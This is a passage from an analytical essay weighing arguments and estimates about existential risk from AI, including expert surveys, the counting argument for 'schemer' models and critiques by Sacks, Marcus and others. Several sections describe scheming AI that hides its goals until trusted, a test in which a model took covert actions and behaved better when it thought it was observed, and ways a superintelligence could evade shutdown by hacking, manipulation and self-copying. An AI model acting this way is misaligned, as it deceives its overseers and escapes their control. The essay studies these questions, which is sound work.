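Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out genuinely likely catastrophes from the start, and the arithmetic supports this. Under titotal's power law, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 threats does is about 0.1%. A researcher in the model who announces a 10% risk is therefore almost certainly wrong, but only because of the distribution titotal chose. Jack_S also pointed out that this researcher never learns anything after making the estimates, whereas people who study AI can run experiments and change their minds.

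Jim Buhler asked where the starting assumption should come from. If a small study reports that a new health charity is a hundred times better than the best existing ones, donors know from the record of past charities that hardly any are that good, and they can lower the estimate accordingly. No such record exists for things that might end humanity. Without some prior idea of how dangerous such threats usually are, nobody can say how far to lower the highest estimate.

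Working on the top-ranked threat can still make sense despite the curse. As MaxReith noted in the same discussion, if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although it is less dangerous than it looks. When some estimates are much less certain than others, a threat with a lower but better-grounded estimate can be the better choice.

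### Independent errors and common errors

The optimizer's curse comes from independent errors, which affect the estimate for one threat without affecting the others, and so push some threats up the ranking and others down. A common error affects every estimate the same way. A map with the wrong scale might make every town look ten times too far away, but the farthest town on the map would still be the farthest in reality. When titotal made his imaginary researcher exaggerate every threat by the same average factor, the ranking didn't change.

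Most real estimates probably contain both kinds of error. For each threat:

log(estimate) = log(true probability) + common error + independent error

Thorstad shows that the climate estimate is too high, which means that the error it shares with the AI estimate and the error specific to climate are large in total. This doesn't show how much of the total is shared, and only the shared error affects the AI estimate.

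Suppose the climate estimate is 100 times too high, which is an error of two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that both kinds of error follow bell curves centred on zero, and that common errors have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and independent errors a standard deviation of 2. The best guess for the common part is then:

2 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.4

An error of 0.4 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 2.5, so a reader who had accepted Ord's 10% for AI should lower it to about 4%. If the standard deviations are swapped, the common part of the error is 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 40, and the figure for AI falls to 0.25%. The same mistake about climate can therefore justify a small or a very large correction to the AI estimate.

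Finding out why the climate estimate was wrong would help show whether the others are wrong too. If Ord misread a study of crop yields, the error is independent and his AI estimate doesn't need to change. If he is reluctant to give very low probabilities to anything frightening, his other estimates share the error. His table is some evidence against that explanation, since it gives one risk odds of only one in a billion. But if his estimates for nuclear war and pandemics also turned out to be about 100 times too high, a shared error would be much more likely.

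It is hard to use both arguments against the figure for AI, because generalising from climate requires a large common error, while the optimizer's curse requires large independent ones. titotal left correlations between threats out of the model and expects that including them would make the curse smaller. Both kinds of error could be large, but a critic who blames the whole climate mistake on a common error can't also use it as an example of an independent one.

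The climate mistake could still support the curse indirectly, by showing how large independent errors can be. If the climate error is independent, an error of exactly this size is about 2.2 times as likely if such errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude as it is if they have a standard deviation of one. A single refuted estimate is therefore modest evidence that the others also contain large errors, though it doesn't show which of them are too high.

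People can also share an error about a single threat. Different groups keep ranking AI among the top threats, which wouldn't happen if each group made its own random mistakes. titotal suggests that a small community overestimated AI early on and then influenced everyone else. Jack_S replied that many people became worried independently, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some Chinese academics. I. J. Good's 1965 argument supports Jack_S, because it is decades older than the community titotal has in mind. But Good didn't give a probability, so titotal could still be right that the numbers spread by imitation.

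### How widely experts disagree

The size of the errors in titotal's model comes from the spread of expert opinion. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of extinction within the next five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Because these answers differ by a factor of ten billion, at least some must be wildly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the high or the low ones are.

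A 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal quotes at length, found much smaller differences between the median answers of whole groups. The survey also tested its method. Some members of the public answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X".

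| Event before 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The new wording and examples lowered the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, and of extinction risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, people's tendency to guess close to a number they have just seen or had in mind.

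This is a clear case of a shared error. At least one version of the question must have produced answers that were wrong by a huge factor, but the error distorted the estimates for AI and for all causes almost equally. The estimate for AI was 40% of the estimate for all causes in the first version and 50% in the second. The public's answers may therefore reflect how dangerous people think AI is compared with other threats, even though they are nearly useless as probabilities.

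Experts may be harder to sway. But in the percentage version, their answers were close to those of non-experts, so the survey may have partly measured how people use percentages.

Some of titotal's other explanations also describe errors that several estimates can share. A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If he follows the same rule for asteroids, pandemics and AI, he will overestimate whichever of those risks are unlikely. If a critic refutes his Yellowstone figure by pointing out this habit, readers have a good reason to ignore his other figures too.

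Other methods produce estimates that are too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, so multiplying the probabilities made the estimate too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises in an argument for AI risk can lead to the same error.

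Discussion doesn't reliably bring people's views closer together. According to titotal, participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament changed their minds very little, even though they could earn money by persuading one another.

Experts have also made errors that would lead them to underestimate a danger. In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey on AI and biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. The institute found that experts were underestimating what AI systems could already do. Correcting that mistake would probably have raised their estimates, whereas correcting Ord's climate change figure lowers it.

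## Four refutations in the AI risk debate and how far each reaches

Most critics of AI risk attack a story or a piece of reasoning rather than a number. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked a story in August 2025 when he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced and endorsed the post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave every rival far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things.

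### One lab far ahead

Sacks was right that no lab had run away from the others by August 2025, so anyone who had predicted a runaway by then was wrong. But people who expect a runaway usually expect it to begin once AI can do most AI research, and expect a close race until then.

Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 10% that one lab pulls far ahead of the others before August 2025, 30% that one does so later and 60% that none ever does. The close race rules out the first and doesn't favour either of the others, so her credence that a lab ever pulls far ahead falls from 40% to 33%. She might lower it further if she thinks the race is close because ideas and staff move quickly between labs, since that would also make it hard for any lab to pull far ahead later. Sacks himself wrote that the situation could change.

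Many arguments for AI risk don't involve a runaway lab at all.

| Argument | Does it need one lab far ahead? |
|---|---|
| One AI system improves itself and takes over before rivals can respond | Yes |
| One company or government uses a large lead to seize power | Yes |
| Misaligned systems from several labs seek power | No |
| The whole field speeds up until people can't keep up | No |
| Someone uses AI to make a weapon | No |
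| People gradually hand over control of the economy | No |
| Competition pushes labs to neglect safety | No, and a close race makes it worse |

Sacks's evidence weakens the arguments in the first two rows. It has little effect on the next four and slightly strengthens the last, because a company with four close rivals has more reason to hurry than one with a comfortable lead.

Sacks didn't dismiss every danger either. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control, and he argued that strong competitors make this harder. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarized his post as the narrower claim that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. His evidence supports that claim much better than it supports his opening sentence.

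He also dismissed predictions of mass job losses, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. His reason was that people still had to prompt the models and check their output. He needed a separate reason for this because five equally good models could replace a worker as well as one could.

Sacks was writing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied that the model was not much bigger than earlier ones, and that it fitted the existing trend in the length of tasks AI could complete. The newsletter warned that people like Sacks might get a false sense of security. Its reply is about how fast the field moves, whereas Sacks's evidence is mostly about the distance between competitors. The two are related:

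lead = pace of progress × rival's delay

If a rival is three months behind and models improve by 8 points a year on some test, the leader is 2 points ahead. If models improve by 40 points a year, the same delay puts the leader 10 points ahead. A close race is therefore compatible with any pace of progress, as long as the delays are short.

### The race in 2026

The leading labs were still close in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Anthropic's best model first on 27 October with a score of 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's. A day later Google took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November Anthropic was first again and OpenAI second. The next day another Google model came third with 61, and three different labs held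 the top three places.

Google's recovery is good evidence for Sacks because it shows that a lab that had fallen a long way behind could still catch up. Google's previous large model had scored only 30 on an earlier version of the index. Its successor reached 53 in September, level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The models also still had different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model was ahead of Anthropic's in mathematics and behind it in programming.

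Sacks had also expected open models, which anyone can download, to stay fairly close to the best models. In October Artificial Analysis reported that the gap on its index had widened from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may be due to new tests, because the company had just changed the index.

Meanwhile, evidence appeared for the mechanism behind the runaway story. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By these estimates, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

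The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysis treats the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

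Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This also weakens the argument from clustering, since a lab may have better models than those in public rankings and could be further ahead than the rankings suggest.

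The race stayed close, which weakens the claim that the first lab to automate some of its research would leave the others behind. But progress sped up, so there is more reason than in August 2025 to worry that AI will start to accelerate its own development, though doubling the pace of research is very different from a takeover within days. Faster research also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

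### How AI would kill everyone

Sacks rejected a story about how AI would take over, whereas Gary Marcus grants the takeover for the sake of argument. He argues that even if machines are superintelligent, want to rule the world and can't be unplugged, someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every last human. He writes that he has never seen anyone in the field do so with nuance, and he finds the best attempt he knows of, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, weak and unconvincing. He also complains that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

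He still takes other dangers seriously. He thinks AI is already doing harm and the concentration of power in a few AI companies is highly dangerous. In 2023 he described how people might use AI to manipulate markets, and how Americans might then blame Russia and perhaps start a nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

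Marcus's inference from the best available argument is good to the extent that, if AI really could kill everyone, someone would probably have found a convincing account by now. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. They argue in the book that people can predict the result without predicting the method. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't say which moves will beat them but can be sure of losing.

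How much the missing account matters depends on who is right about this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction, and a 10% chance that somebody would produce a convincing account even if the danger weren't real. She searches thoroughly and finds none.

| Chance that someone would have a convincing account if the danger is real | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|
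| 80% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

The first row is close to Marcus's view, and the last row is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. The last row also creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it implies that finding a convincing account would not be evidence of danger. A reader who became more worried because of the book's extinction story can't also treat the story's flaws as irrelevant.

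People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as the chess comparison illustrates. But we know Stockfish will win because strong programs have beaten humans in a huge number of games, whereas no AI system has ever fought humanity. Chess players also start with equal pieces. If the human starts with enough extra pieces, the human wins, however clever the program is. An AI system would start with no hands and with people running its power stations, and the comparison doesn't settle whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome those disadvantages.

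Optimists can make the same reply by saying that we can't predict how people would survive, but that people are resourceful and always find a way. Marcus's remark about underestimating humanity comes close to this. Neither side should accept this reply from the other without evidence about how large the advantage on each side would be.

Even if a superintelligent system would certainly defeat humanity, it might leave some people alive. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarise the book's view as follows: AI systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing alien goals. That would make Marcus's point about war less relevant, because a system that covered the planet with solar panels might not have to fight in any ordinary sense. But the argument then requires evidence that the systems will have such goals, and Barnett and his co-authors complain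 that the book offers no theory that data could test.

Marcus's doubt should apply to any argument that AI could kill every human. It applies to an engineered pathogen, for example, because killing people on remote islands and in submarines is much harder than killing most people in cities. It hardly affects the worry that a dictator could use AI to rule forever, or that people could permanently lose control of their future while staying alive. Those outcomes are existential risks under the usual definition, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest using the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. Under their definition, AI could still ruin our future even if it posed no existential risk.

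In the headline of his post, Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, so even if he completely refuted the 2030 prediction, that would leave open whether AI will kill everyone later.

### Counting deceptive goals

The book's critics ask why an AI system would end up with goals that are bad for people. One answer that had many supporters a few years ago was the counting argument. Its best-known version, from a report by Joe Carlsmith, is about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. On this argument, almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well until its developers trusted it, while a system that sincerely tries to do what they want needs much more specific goals. There are many more possible schemers than sincere systems, so training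 will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parallel argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. A neural network can learn a rule from its training examples, or it can overfit, which means fitting those examples but giving useless answers to everything else. There are many more ways to overfit than to learn the rule, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

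They illustrate the numbers with an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 pairs. The number of ways to answer all the pairs while getting those 992 right is:

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

This number has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other sums wrong. Yet networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Larger networks, which have even more ways to go wrong, usually do better than smaller ones.

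It is also possible to build the bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training could have found networks like these, but it found one that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the idea that every possibility is equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Training a network isn't like rolling a die, because it reaches some networks far more easily than others. The mistake is easier to see if we write the odds of getting a schemer as a product:

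odds of a schemer = (number of schemers / number of sincere systems) × (average chance of reaching each schemer / average chance of reaching each sincere system)

The counting argument gives an estimate of the first fraction but not the second. Suppose there are a million possible schemers for every sincere system. If training is ten million times as likely to reach each sincere system as each schemer, the odds are ten to one against a schemer. If it is only ten thousand times as likely, the odds are a hundred to one in favour of a schemer. We can't learn from counting which of these two ratios is closer to the truth.

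The refutation passes the test for parallel arguments because the overfitting argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so the fault is in the inference. Even people who worry about scheming have agreed that the strict version of the argument is weak. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, in which scheming deserves some weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seemed to be lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith had already admitted that his version was "not especially principled".

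But the parallel doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Overfitting was a real problem for earlier networks, and researchers spent years learning how to avoid it. Developers can also detect it by testing networks on new examples, and they discard those that fail. A good schemer would pass those tests, because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking. The second fraction in the formula was tiny for overfitting but could be much larger for scheming.

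Goals might also differ from behaviour by being more basic. If a system stored its goal in a separate part that could hold any goal equally well, counting goals might make sense even though counting behaviours doesn't. Belrose and Pope think real networks are not built this way, because keeping general machinery ready for every possible goal would be wasteful. They see a network's "goal" as a summary of many learned habits. This view is reasonable, but it is a claim about how networks work that experiments could show to be wrong.

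Belrose and Pope claimed more than their refutation supports. They wrote that nearly all arguments for taking scheming seriously rely on the principle of indifference, and that without it there is very little reason to worry. That might have been fair in early 2024, but experiments have since provided reasons that don't depend on counting arguments.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models would take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of test cases, and in 0.4% after the researchers trained it against such behaviour. The models sometimes realised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, which may explain part of the improvement. This counts somewhat against Belrose and Pope's view that training is biased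 against systems whose behaviour changes dramatically in response to subtle cues. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus still described behaviour that undermines control as a practical problem.

These results are separate evidence that deception occurs in trained systems and that developers can't yet be sure they have removed it. They don't support the counting argument's stronger conclusion, that training would produce schemers most of the time. In the experiments, o3 acted covertly in a minority of the cases that researchers had designed to tempt it, and hiding a mistake in a test is very different from pursuing a secret plan for months.

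Doubt about the counting argument should extend to every argument with the same form. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the broader example that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent system will probably have a deadly one. It adds the condition that we have no good reason to think training selects strongly for safe goals. The argument then depends almost entirely on what training selects for. An optimist would make the same mistake by saying that killing everyone requires one very specific chain of events, while humanity could survive in countless ways.

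In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument for AI risk to creationism. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could not have found the working ones by chance. The comparison is fair if the point is that neither evolution nor training searches at random. Readers who reject the AI argument simply because creationists use a similar one commit an association fallacy. The comparison doesn't weaken arguments about misuse or dictatorship, which don't rely on counting possible goals.

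### When the sceptics' arguments fail

People who think AI is dangerous can also conclude too much from refuting weak arguments. Swoboda and colleagues examined three arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI. They chose these arguments for their popularity in the media and found none convincing.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Its supporters say that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and leads politicians to focus on the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect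 if the argument were right. Like the argument's supporters, Marcus claims that investors add billions every time someone warns that AI will kill us all.

Refuting the Distraction Argument gives us no reason to think an AI catastrophe is more likely, because the argument isn't about how likely one is. We can't tell whether a danger is real from whether talking about it distracts people.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and poor regulation. Since we already have reason to reduce those failings, the argument goes, we have little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we might need to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. They add that the argument risks becoming trivial. If every disaster involving a machine counts as a human failing because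 a human built the machine, advice to reduce human failings gives no guidance. Like the Distraction Argument, this one is mainly about where to put money and effort, so refuting it makes takeover research easier to justify but provides hardly any evidence that a takeover will happen.

The Checkpoints Argument does bear on how likely a catastrophe is. On this argument, superintelligent AI could be dangerous, but people would have many chances to stop it. They could decide not to build it, as Steven Pinker advised about a "Doomsday Computer" ("don't build one"). They could also refuse to give it weapons, keep control of its power supply or switch it off.

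Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligent system could hack into weapons facilities, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build such a system, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. They note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

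Their reply about the later checkpoints assumes a great deal. They define a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, and infer that it could acquire money, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. A system could be better than any human at all of these and still fail, since defenders might have equally capable AI. The reply also doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people might be able to switch off easily. The reply therefore shows that the checkpoints can't guarantee safety, but not that they are useless.

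Swoboda and colleagues conclude only that the three arguments don't give compelling reasons to set existential risk aside. They don't claim to have shown that the risk is high, and they note that there are other arguments against it. The sceptics' popular arguments may not be their best ones, and refuting Pinker doesn't answer Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems would want power badly enough.

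### Failed criticism as evidence

Some writers have argued that failed criticism is evidence of danger. *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, an old post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a reader can find an argument convincing and still miss its flaw. The reader has better grounds for trusting the argument if many clever critics have attacked it and none has found a serious flaw. The post attributes 30% of the AI risk argument's strength to the argument itself and 70% to its critics' failure to refute it.

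The basic reasoning is correct. If a successful criticism would lower our credence in an argument, a failed one should raise it at least slightly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an argument for AI risk is sound. A capable critic attacks it. The reader thinks the critic would expose a flaw with probability 0.6 if the argument is unsound, and would seem to expose one with probability 0.05 if it is sound. If the criticism fails, the reader's credence should rise to about 50%:

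(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.50

But how much a failed criticism should raise the reader's credence depends on who judges that it failed. If the judge is a committed believer who recognises only one in ten successful criticisms, hearing that another critic has failed should raise the reader's credence only from 30% to 31%. This is a serious problem for the post, because its author counts a well-known critique of AI risk research as a failure partly on the basis of their own reply to it. One commenter pointed out that creationists are equally sure they have answered their critics.

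Other commenters raised more limits. They argued that a hundred experts who make the same mistaken objection provide little more evidence than one, although someone replied that the repetition might show they had no better objection. They also argued that experts who study an argument and remain unconvinced are evidence against it, even if their stated objections are poor, and that good critics may not have bothered to read the case for AI risk because it was then spread across long, scattered essays.

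A criticism also has to address an argument before its failure can support that argument. Refuting the Distraction Argument is no evidence that misaligned systems will seek power, because the Distraction Argument doesn't dispute that they will. Refuting the Checkpoints Argument is some evidence that a dangerous system would be hard to stop, provided that its supporters would probably have found a better version if one existed. Pinker's short remark wasn't an attempt to find the strongest version, so its weakness is poor evidence that such a system would be hard to stop.

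The post also gives a rule that is less comfortable for people who worry about AI. If supporters have to keep patching an argument to protect it from criticism, it is probably flawed. Anyone who counts failed criticisms as support therefore has to count successful ones against the argument, including Belrose and Pope's. People who gave up the counting argument and now cite experiments on deception may seem to be patching it. But the experiments are new evidence if they would have turned out differently had the models been honest, even though some of the people citing them used to believe a bad argument.
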